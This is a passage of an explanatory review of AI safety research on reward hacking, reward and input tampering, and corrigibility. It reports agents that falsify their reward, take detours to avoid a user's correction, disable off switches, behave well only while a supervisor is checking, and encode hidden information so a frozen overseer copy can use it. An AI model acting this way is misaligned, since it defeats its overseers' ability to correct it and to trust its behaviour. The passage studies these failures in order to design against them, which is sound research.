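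The proof gives little information about speed because it relies on an agent that moves at random until it has seen every state from every vantage point. For a five-by-five grid with five actions, the bound on the expected time is about 76 quadrillion steps. An agent that moved deliberately from one vantage point to the next would need far fewer.

Some ways of learning from people don't meet the condition. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers what a person wants by watching what the person does, so it learns mainly about states close to its current one. Everitt and colleagues construct a two-state example in which the agent's perception fails in the second state. There the agent always perceives the person as trying to stay, but the person leaves half the time. Two explanations predict these same observations. Either the person wants to stay and often fails, or the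 person wants to leave, often fails, and the agent misreads the attempts. If the agent believes that sensor faults are rare, it concludes that the person prefers the second state and remains there permanently, even though the person may prefer the first.

Stories about human values do better on this test because an agent can hear a story about any state from almost anywhere. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps. This approach also does better if those rewards are careful human evaluations that the agent receives in the laboratory, because they then satisfy the safe-state condition.

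The vote assumes that whether a reading is wrong depends on where the agent is when it takes the reading, not on what the reading is about. The shower example makes this assumption look more natural than it is. If the robot's owner wrongly believes that showers are good for robots, the owner will give the same wrong answer in every room, and the vote will return that answer. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) proves a version of this for an agent that learns from other people's ratings. The paper constructs two worlds with identical ratings but different best actions. Even methods designed to combine unreliable ratings cannot distinguish the two worlds, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. An audit, which reports whether the chosen action was the best one, can tell them apart.

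Trustworthy outside judgments, where available, can repair a bad reward function. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with preference feedback. To test the method, the paper adds a bonus to three transitions in each of three small random worlds. The policies that look best under the altered reward rank only at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles under the intended one. The paper also proves an upper bound on total regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the bound for a run 100 times as long is only about ten times as large. The proof assumes that preferences follow a known statistical model of choice, but real people's preferences may not.

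### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that can't check its estimate against another source can still avoid maximising it. Quantilisation does this by choosing at random among options that look good. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) devised the method, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the reason for it with a program that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

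Taylor's version starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what people normally do. It ranks the actions by estimated value and samples from the top fraction q, which makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If one in 10,000 ordinary actions is disastrous and q is 0.1, the agent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a disastrous one. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains that, among all rules with the same 1/q limit, this one achieves the highest estimated value.

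Everitt and colleagues adapt the idea to corrupt rewards. Their agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. Suppose 1 of 1,000 states is corrupt. Their formula for the best threshold, δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), where q is again the number of corrupt states and |S| the number of all states, gives about 0.968. Because good states are common, at least 32 states qualify. The agent therefore has at most a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one, and otherwise it earns at least 0.968 per step. Its average regret is at most

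1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))² ≈ 0.06

compared with nearly 1 for the Bayesian agents.

Other kinds of randomness, such as occasional exploration, offer less protection. If a hundred actions lead to the shower and only one leads to the kitchen, a random action will almost always lead to the shower. The quantilising agent is equally likely to choose either place, no matter how many actions lead to each.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid. One corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 but an intended reward of 0. The observed and intended rewards are both 0.9 on goal tiles and both 0.1 on empty tiles. They ran each agent 100 times, with a million steps per run. The table gives the average intended reward per step.

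| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 per step, but its true reward was almost zero because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Softmax, which picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimates, did only slightly better. The quantilising agent did much better with two or four goals, but its results varied widely between runs because one unlucky choice can ruin a whole run.

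No tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds admit the same tiles. A uniform choice among them should earn about 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals roughly match these figures, but with one goal the agent earned far less at the two higher thresholds. The definition of the agent does not explain this shortfall. The regret bound gives no guarantee here because it assumes that good states are common, and most tiles in the grid are poor.

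The case for quantilisation depends on that assumption. Everitt and colleagues point out that circling in the *CoastRunners* boat race scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent willing to give up that 20% could choose among many winning strategies. But if almost every high-scoring option is corrupt, choosing at random among them achieves little. Restraint protects an agent only from errors that are rare in its ordinary behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates how selection affects average true reward in a system that samples n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Without selection, the average is 0.31. With one proxy, stronger selection first raises it to about 0.68 and then drives it towards 0.10. With another proxy, it falls from the start, because the error affects an output the system already produces readily.

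Quantilisation also lowers an agent's performance where the reward signal is sound, because it limits the agent's planning everywhere. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the protection doesn't justify this loss.

### Tampering with the input

The corrupt-reward model leaves open what happens when the agent can control the corruption. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had examined an extreme case in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, which places a "delusion box" between an idealised agent and the world. Everything the agent observes, including its reward, passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to replace any of it.

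An agent that maximises reward would program the box to output a constant 1. It need not even be certain that the box exists. Let P be its probability that the box exists and r̄ the reward it expects if it leaves an existing box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

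P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent uses the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the agent needs to be about 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau argue that changing the agent's aim rarely helps. A goal-seeking agent can have the box display the observations that signal success, and a prediction-seeking agent can have it produce a perfectly predictable sequence. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use, because the box can show the agent only what the agent put there. When the world can also alter the agent's program, the reward-maximising agent acts as though its only aim were to survive, because only a change to its program could end its stream of perfect rewards.

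Ring and Orseau present these as "statements" with "arguments", and Bill Hibbard noted in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments are not complete proofs. He proposed that an agent calculate its utility from its model of the world instead of from its raw observations.

In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues treat the delusion box as a case of a more general problem, input tampering. Designers of a reward function assume some relationship between what the agent's sensors show and the facts that matter for the task. This relationship may vary a little, as when a robot turns its head, but the agent tampers with the input if it pushes the relationship outside the range the designers intended. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that it has arrived, and then stop driving.

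In their worked example, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can see four tiles at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to the camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. This blocks the agent's own view of the world if it steers by the same camera, but has no downside for the agent if the reward function uses a separate one.

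One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, so that an agent that went to fetch the pictures gets no reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But the function in their proof rewards the agent for following that policy, so the designers could program the policy directly instead.

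Hibbard's other remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens can still believe that the real diamond is across the room, so its reward does not rise. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and if observations the agent hasn't tampered with sometimes show its progress on the task. It can also give the agent a reason to resist changes to its own predictive model, since a reward function tuned to one way of encoding beliefs may misinterpret another. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no such reason if it plans as though its present model will stay in use. Separate problems arise when an agent can alter the reward function itself, rather than the function's inputs.

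### REALab

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called for simulated worlds in which a delusion box is a natural part of the environment. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind built one and described it in *REALab* (2020). In this three-dimensional world, an agent collects apples and reads its reward from the distance between two blocks, which it can pick up and move. Moving one block falsifies a single reading, while moving the other falsifies every reading after that.

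An ordinary reward-maximising agent went straight to the blocks, carried them apart and ignored the apples. An agent trained to imitate a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent learned from advice about each action's long-run value and tried to maximise that advice one step at a time. It collected apples until its route happened to bring it next to the blocks, then picked up the blocks.

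Kumar and colleagues could measure how far a reading differed from the value the reward function had written, but they had no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from carelessness. They expect tampering to be more likely when a single action can have large effects, as when a planner gives instructions to other programs. They also expect it to be more likely when the task requires contact with the source of the feedback. For example, an assistant that talks to its supervisor all day has more chances to influence the feedback than a robot that moves boxes.

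### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a practical form of decoupling in REALab. A supervisor scores how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, so the agent only needs to choose the action with the highest approval and doesn't have to plan ahead.

Approval alone does not remove the incentive to tamper. Suppose an agent can work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or push a block, which the supervisor scores at 0 but which adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. If each score is for the action the agent has just taken, working earns 1 and pushing earns 10.

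Decoupled approval separates the action taken from the action judged. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and uses the score to update only its tendency to choose the action it asked about. Suppose the agent currently pushes half the time. Questions about working then get an average score of 1 + 5 = 6, and questions about pushing get 0 + 5 = 5. The agent carries out a push during half of each kind of question, which raises both averages by 5, so working still scores 1 higher than pushing.

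The proof for policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly, makes the same point. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) the true approval, c the corruption and π the policy. The expected update is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c)∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k)∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The corruption splits off into a separate term because the agent draws k independently of the action that causes the corruption. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 for every θ, so only the true approval remains.

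The Q-learning version needs another correction because the policy changes during training. When the agent pushes often, it also asks about pushing often, so questions about pushing tend to coincide with inflated scores even though neither causes the other. The correction gives more weight to answers about actions the agent rarely asks about. In a two-action test with the scores used above, 98 of 100 corrected runs favoured the approved action for more than 80% of the steps, compared with 15 without the correction and none under ordinary approval learning.

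In the main REALab task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if a reading was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
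| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained directly on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained directly on the true reward had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% presumably came from accidental bumps. Decoupled policy-gradient learning matched that rate, but most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from approval and short-sightedness, before any decoupling. The difference in return between the two policy-gradient agents is also too small to be strong evidence, because returns varied by up to 1 between training runs.

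Decoupling made a clearer difference in 1,000 small random worlds where the corruption was larger than the rewards. The decoupled agent reached at least 80% of the supervisor's return in all of them, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35%. The contrast fits what Kumar and colleagues saw with the advice-following agent, which is that a short-sighted agent tampers when it comes across an opportunity but doesn't look for one, so decoupling matters most where opportunities lie on the agent's normal route.

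The detector caught every episode with tampering when Uesato and colleagues tried it on an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that trained with the detector's penalty learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These guarantees assume that the corruption adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score specifically when the agent asks about those same actions. For example, an assistant that persuades its user that persuasion is good would get a higher score for persuading, even if it asked at another time. The experiments also used a neural network with access to the true rewards as the supervisor, and the agents trained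 for about 100 million steps. Human supervisors would judge far fewer actions and would never see the results of many of them.

Trying each proposed action and scoring what follows would spare the supervisor this work, but it can bring back reward hacking. *MONA* (2025), which also combines short-sighted training with far-sighted approval, tested a version in which a frozen copy of the agent played out the rest of each episode and the final return served as the approval. In a simulated loan office, the agent learned to hide an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy then used the nationality in its decision. To prevent this, the overseer has to base approval on how good the plan looks in advance, not on how it turns out.

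## An agent that can change its own reward function: the rocks and diamonds gridworld

An agent that tapes a fake diamond to its camera lens falsifies the input to its reward function without changing the function. But the function is usually a computer program on a nearby machine, and a capable agent might change that too. Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. An agent trained on the score could in principle use the bug to rewrite the score directly.

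In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues reduce this problem to a small grid. The agent can push one diamond and two rocks around by walking into them, and at each step its observed reward is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each Θ is a parameter with the value +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. By mistake, the agent starts with the opposite values.

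Three special tiles can change these parameters. A user stands on one of them, and when the agent walks over it, both parameters take their intended values. Each of the other two tiles flips the sign of one parameter whenever the agent steps on it. The user is directly below the agent's starting tile and a wall is to its right, so the direct route passes over the user's tile and the agent can avoid the correction only by taking a detour. Everitt and colleagues count visiting the parameter tiles as tampering, and they also count the detour, even though it leaves the reward function unchanged.

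Suppose the goal area has room for all three objects. With the intended parameters, the agent does best by bringing in only the diamond, for an observed reward of 1 per step. With the initial parameters, it does best by bringing in the two rocks, for an observed reward of 2 and an intended reward of −2. With both parameters at +1, it does best by bringing in all three objects, for an observed reward of 3 and an intended reward of 1 − 2 = −1. The intended parameters therefore give the agent the lowest observed reward of the three settings.

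### From action to reward function to reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse the agent's incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show influence, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

Let A₁ be the agent's first action, S₂ the arrangement of the grid one step later, Θ₂ the reward parameters at that step and R₂ the reward. The diagram contains the path

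A₁ → S₂ → R₂

which represents earning reward by moving objects. It also contains

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

which represents earning reward by changing what counts as reward. Because of this path, an agent that maximises observed reward may have a reason to tamper. The diagram cannot establish that it does, since an arrow marks only a possible influence. If the reward function already gave the maximum reward everywhere, for example, the agent would gain nothing by changing it. But if no path runs from an action through the reward function to a reward, the agent has no such reason, however capable it is. The designs that follow all try to remove or redirect that path.

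### Judging the future by the present reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed current-reward optimisation for Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. At step k, a standard agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps t, where Θ_t are the reward function's parameters at step t. A current-reward agent instead maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), using its present reward function to score every future step. Θ_k is set before the agent acts at step k, so nothing it does from then on can change those parameters.

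Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an early test in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. Their version of the gridworld started with the right reward function, but the agent could change the rules by pushing words around, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. There were more rocks than diamonds, so a standard agent learned to push the word for reward to make rocks earn reward, and then gathered rocks. The current-reward agent learned separate value estimates for rocks and diamonds, and acted on whichever one matched its current reward function. It did not tamper, and it received less observed reward than the standard agent but did much better at gathering diamonds. Opryshko and colleagues have since built the same principle into a practical training safeguard, which they tested on rocks and diamonds among other tasks.

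When the initial reward function is wrong, the result depends on whether a current-reward agent considers future changes to its reward function when it plans. The agent may change its plan whenever its reward function changes, so it could spend some steps pushing rocks into the goal area and later push them out again. Everitt and colleagues call agents that take this into account "TI-considering" (TI stands for time-inconsistency) and agents that don't "TI-ignoring". They are called change-anticipating and change-ignoring agents below.

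Suppose the agent has 20 steps left, the detour around the user takes two of them, and moving the objects takes no time. The change-anticipating agent predicts that if it passes the user, it will gather the diamond from then on. By its present reward function, that is worth −1 × 20 = −20. If it takes the detour, it will go on to gather rocks, which is worth 2 × 18 = 36. So it avoids the user. Its present reward function can't change, but its action can still affect its later reward function and, through that, its own later actions:

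A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The change-ignoring agent plans as though its current reward function will guide all its future actions. It expects to gather rocks on either route, so it values the direct route at 2 × 20 = 40 and the detour at 36. It takes the direct route, its parameters change as it passes the user, and it gathers the diamond.

This agent passes the user only because the user is in the way. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks until the end.

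### Learning what the user wants

A direct learner treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting rocks and not diamonds, and 40% to the reverse. Gathering rocks immediately has an expected intended reward of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 per step. If the agent visits the user first, it can then gather the right objects, for an expected 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 per step. It will therefore go to the user, even in a far corner, if enough steps remain to make the trip worthwhile.

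A direct learner has to account for what it would learn while carrying out each plan. Everitt and colleagues warn that it is easy to make the mistake of scoring every plan by the agent's best guess from the evidence so far. Gathering rocks then scores 0.4 per step with or without a visit to the user, and the result is another change-ignoring agent.

It also needs a rule for how strongly a correction counts as evidence. The agent can't learn this rule from experience because it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to supply it. If they wrongly specify that the user answers at random, the agent will stay at 60% after the user asks for diamonds and will keep gathering rocks. Some researchers suggest deriving the rule from the assumption that users act more or less rationally, but this does not cover corrections that the agent itself has corrupted.

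A counterfactual learner does not need such a rule. It maximizes the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed "safe" policy, which in the gridworld is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user responds can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Walking around the user would not change the prediction.

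That can also make the agent ignore legitimate corrections. Suppose it scratches the floor while pushing a rock, and the user adds a penalty for scratches. Under the safe policy, the agent would have stood beside the user and scratched nothing, so the user would not have added the penalty. The agent therefore disregards it. The method also assumes that the user would respond by the same rules in the imagined case as in the real one.

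The table compares the five designs. Its last column gives the intended reward per step once the agent has finished moving objects, again assuming all three fit in the goal area.

| Design | What it does | Why | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Sets both parameters to +1 and gathers everything | This gives the highest observed reward | −1 |
| Current-reward, change-anticipating | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, gathers rocks | A new reward function would make it stop gathering rocks | −2 |
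| Current-reward, change-ignoring | Passes the user, gathers the diamond | It sees no reason to avoid or seek a change | 1 |
| Direct learner | Visits the user first, gathers the diamond | The user's correction is evidence about the intended reward | 1 |
| Counterfactual learner | Gathers the diamond | The safe policy would have led to a reward for diamonds | 1 |

Both learners belong to a class of "uninfluenceable" methods, in which the agent's actions do not affect the reward function it can expect to infer. The agent may still speed up its learning in unwelcome ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the user.

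### Three assumptions

The results for current-reward agents depend on assumptions about the reward function. The diagrams represent these assumptions by leaving out arrows. Everitt and colleagues note that the assumptions would be easy to overlook without the diagrams and may not fully hold in many settings.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. This condition fails if others can read the reward function. For example, an agent negotiating with another program might rewrite its own reward function to prove that it will cooperate, because the rewrite changes how the other program behaves.

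It must also be uninformative, meaning it gives no clues about what will happen next in the world. If it does give clues, a change-anticipating agent might modify its reward function just to see how the user reacts. A change-ignoring agent has no such motive if it plans as though it will never observe its later reward functions.

Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning that it may depend on where the rocks and diamonds are but not on which reward function the agent has. A function that added a bonus for every step on which Θ_rock was +1 would give even a change-ignoring agent a direct reason to protect that parameter.

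When all three assumptions hold, a change-anticipating agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. The change-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it, even if the reward function is informative.

### Protecting the reward function also protects its mistakes

The change-anticipating agent would lose 36 − (−20) = 56 by passing the user, as measured by its current reward function. It would lose just as much if a hacker or a stray memory error changed the parameters in the same way. It resists both corrections and accidents because it uses its current reward function to evaluate them.

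When the agent takes the detour, it estimates the value of the remaining steps at 36, but their true value is −36. This case differs from most value corruption because the reward function was already wrong before the agent moved. The detour only kept the user from correcting it, much as the tribe's ritual before dawn preserved a false belief.

The change-ignoring agent has the opposite weakness. Suppose it started with the intended parameters, and the tile that flips Θ_rock lay on its direct route. It would step on the tile, acquire a reward for rocks and bring in rocks as well as diamonds. If a change on the agent's route is a correction with probability p and damage otherwise, the change-ignoring agent ends up with the right reward function with probability p, and the change-anticipating agent with probability 1 − p. Neither agent can estimate p, so the designers have to decide which danger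 is greater.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a partial compromise in which the agent learns its reward function from the user but ignores the possibility that someone will change the learning process. The agent could then plan for corrections it expects. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch off the learning and freeze the reward function at its current value without the agent resisting.

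### Algorithms that don't notice interference

The change-ignoring agent is less contrived than it seems. It plans on a false assumption about its own future, but some standard learning algorithms make a similar assumption, even though no one designed it as a safety measure. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show this for changes to an agent's actions. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a rule to the usual model, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. The rule could represent a supervisor who overrides the agent, or a worn motor.

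Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the end of a corridor, but a supervisor stops it half the time. It can first disable the off switch, which reduces its reward by 2. Walking straight down the corridor is worth 5 on average, and disabling the switch first is worth 8. Q-learning calculates values as if the robot will take the best action at every later step, which in the corridor is to keep walking. It therefore values the direct route at 10, and the robot leaves the switch alone.

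Langlois and Everitt prove that this holds generally. If every combination of state and action keeps coming up, Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered. Sarsa, a related algorithm, updates its estimates using the next action instead of the best one, so the result depends on which action counts as the next one. "Virtual" Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's policy and ignores interference, as Q-learning does. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that actually happened, so an agent using it would value the corridor at 5 and disable the switch. Empirical Sarsa's equations may also have no solution.

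Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by the total reward they earn, take all interference into account. Langlois and Everitt trained each kind of agent in three small environments. One had an off switch, and another had a bottle of whisky that gave a small reward but made most of the agent's later moves random.

In the third environment, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one, but had a 10% chance of getting the other task, so it saw both. Doing the task honestly earned a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function added 1 in either case. Before the real task, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent received a reward of −3. The averages in the table follow from these figures, without discounting.

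| Algorithm | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky | Under simulated oversight | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, tries to exploit both | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation, exploits it | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Chooses the real task, works honestly in the simulation, exploits reality | 2.7 |

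An agent that always chose the real task and worked honestly would earn an average reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by learning a policy that behaved well only when the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they expose the flaw to the supervisor.

Ignoring interference has a drawback in the whisky example, where the algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky because they didn't account for the random moves that would follow. Designers can avoid this by recording the move the agent chose instead of the move it made, so that drunkenness counts as part of the environment. This works only when the interference depends on the agent's choice in its current state, not on its whole policy.

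Everitt and colleagues take these results as a hint that Q-learning may also ignore changes to its reward function. But the protection comes from a lasting error in the value estimate. The robot in the corridor expects 10 and gets 5 on average, and no amount of experience corrects the estimate. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that ignoring what is known about such overrides is generally suboptimal. A more capable learner that modelled its supervisor would notice the reward it was losing by ignoring them.

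### The Corrigibility Transformation

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) tries to make an agent accept correction without hiding anything from it. Designers name certain channels for legitimate corrections, such as a shutdown button. The agent should accept any update that arrives through these channels, but it remains free to guard against all other changes.

The construction begins by giving the agent a free way to refuse these updates, so that each action comes in a version that accepts and a version that refuses. For every action, the agent then estimates the long-run value it would achieve under its original goal if it refused. This estimate becomes the reward for both versions, and accepting earns a small bonus δ:

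R_C(s, a) = Q_G(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts

Q_G is the long-run value under the original goal G. The discount factor is 0, so the agent considers only this immediate reward. It receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so the action cannot tamper with the reward.

Suppose the agent in the rocks and diamonds gridworld could walk past the user and decline the correction. With the figures used earlier and a bonus of 1, its options are:

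| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 40 | 40 |
| Direct route, accept | −20 | 41 |
| Detour, refuse | 36 | 36 |
| Detour, accept | 36 | 37 |

The agent takes the direct route, accepts the user's correction and gathers the diamond. It still protects its reward function from accidental changes by avoiding the parameter tiles, which are not a designated channel. If it flipped Θ_diamond, it would later bring in all three objects, worth only 2 − 1 = 1 per step under its original goal. Like the change-ignoring agent, it would not cross the grid to find a user in a far corner, because it gets the bonus whether or not an update arrives.

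The detour earns less than the direct route because it takes two extra steps. If the two were equally short, both would earn 41 and the agent might take either. Hudson therefore advises designers to make sure that blocking an update always reduces the agent's reward.

Hudson proves the method works for any goal that doesn't place value on the agent having a particular goal, a condition close to the state-based assumption. Until an update arrives, the transformed agent does as well by the original goal as an agent that pursues that goal directly. This comparison assumes the same action has the same consequences whatever the agent's goal is. It would fail if, for example, people treated an agent differently because they knew it would accept correction.

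In one of Hudson's experiments, an agent had to cross two tiles that could shut it down, each with a button that disabled it. Only one tile was a designated channel, and it sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. Agents trained with the transformation accepted that shutdown in 89% of runs when both tiles were active and in 92% when only the designated tile was active. No other configuration exceeded 10%. Agents that had no way to refuse pressed the button that disabled the designated tile in 63% and 80% of runs, respectively.

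Other agents received a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown, four times the reward for reaching the goal, yet they accepted it in only 9% of runs. In theory, a reward that large should have made them accept. All the agents had first trained on examples of refusing shutdown, so the experiment partly measures how quickly each method overcame that initial training.

In a second experiment, the agent earned reward for picking any fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. Agents trained with the transformation accepted an update in 95% to 98% of tests, compared with about 5% for standard agents. Those that could not refuse updates learned to avoid the supervised fruit. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but agents trained with that reward accepted only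 74% of the time when fruit was scarce.

Hudson also described the transformed goal to language models in a prompt, and they almost entirely stopped trying to disable a monitor. This is weaker evidence because the prompt included an explicit instruction not to disable it.

The method depends on good estimates of what would happen after a refusal. To learn them, an agent must sometimes refuse updates during training, though Hudson expects the refusal rate can fall towards zero. A commenter on Hudson's post *defining corrigible and useful goals* objected that collecting this experience looks feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model would need less of it, and that the difficulty applies to training advanced agents in general.

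The same reader questioned the assumption that the agent chooses actions only for what they cause, since language models may reason differently. Hudson calls this reliance on causal decision theory one of the work's two largest theoretical limitations. The other concerns agents that build other agents. Hudson extends the transformation to penalise building agents that would resist correction, but this requires a definition of creating an agent, and none exists.

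Even if all of this works, the agent will accept a bad update as readily as a good one if it comes through a designated channel. Someone with access to that channel could replace the agent's beneficial goal with a private one, so Hudson argues that developers need to control who may send updates and which changes they may make.

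## Agents that can rewrite their own goals or decision rules

The agent in the rocks and diamonds gridworld could change its goal only by flipping two signs. An agent that can edit its own source code could give itself any goal, or keep its goal and change the rule it uses to pick actions. Such an edit affects every later choice, including later edits.

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that advanced AI systems would protect their goals even if nobody designed them to. It assumes a system that represents its goal as a utility function, which scores outcomes by desirability. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, Omohundro describes an agent that loves books but might acquire the goal of burning them, through a random mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion. The agent can foresee that it would burn books after the change, and it refuses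 the change because it judges that future by its present goal. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal, since an agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it.

Omohundro allows a few exceptions, in which an agent benefits from changing its own goals. If an agent's goal is to maximise the time for which its stored utility function equals zero, it does best by rewriting that function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might change its goals so that it would take revenge even when doing so harms itself, and show its new code to its rivals, who would then leave it alone. His later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), adds that a very poor system might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products.

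He also doubted that designers could just forbid self-modification. An agent without access to its own code, or with a built-in aversion to editing it, might build another agent to run the improved version. If so, it is safer to design agents that have no incentive to make harmful changes.

### Three ways to value a changed future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument and finds that whether it holds depends on how the agent values the future. In the paper's model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy the agent will use at the next step. In a variant, the agent instead chooses its next utility function, and its next policy is the optimal one for that function. The two versions are nearly equivalent because any policy is optimal for some utility function, such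 as one that assigns maximum utility to following that policy.

Learning does not count as self-modification in this model. A Q-learning agent changes its choices as it gains experience, but a fixed rule determines how it responds to any experience. The model lets the agent make any change to itself at any time. Real systems have fewer options, so a proof that an agent avoids harmful changes also applies to them.

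The paper's main example is a general-purpose agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function initially equals this reward. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

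Suppose γ is 0.9 and good play earns an average of 0.6 per step, which gives a long-run value of 6. After the command, every move looks equally good to the agent, so it plays carelessly and earns 0.1 per step by the original function. It can send the command together with one last good move. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value that option.

| Agent | Utility function it judges the future by | Policy it expects to follow | Value of playing on | Value of sending the command |
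|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 |

The ignorant and realistic agents both use current-reward optimisation. They are general forms of the change-ignoring and change-anticipating agents in the gridworld. Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each of the three agents.

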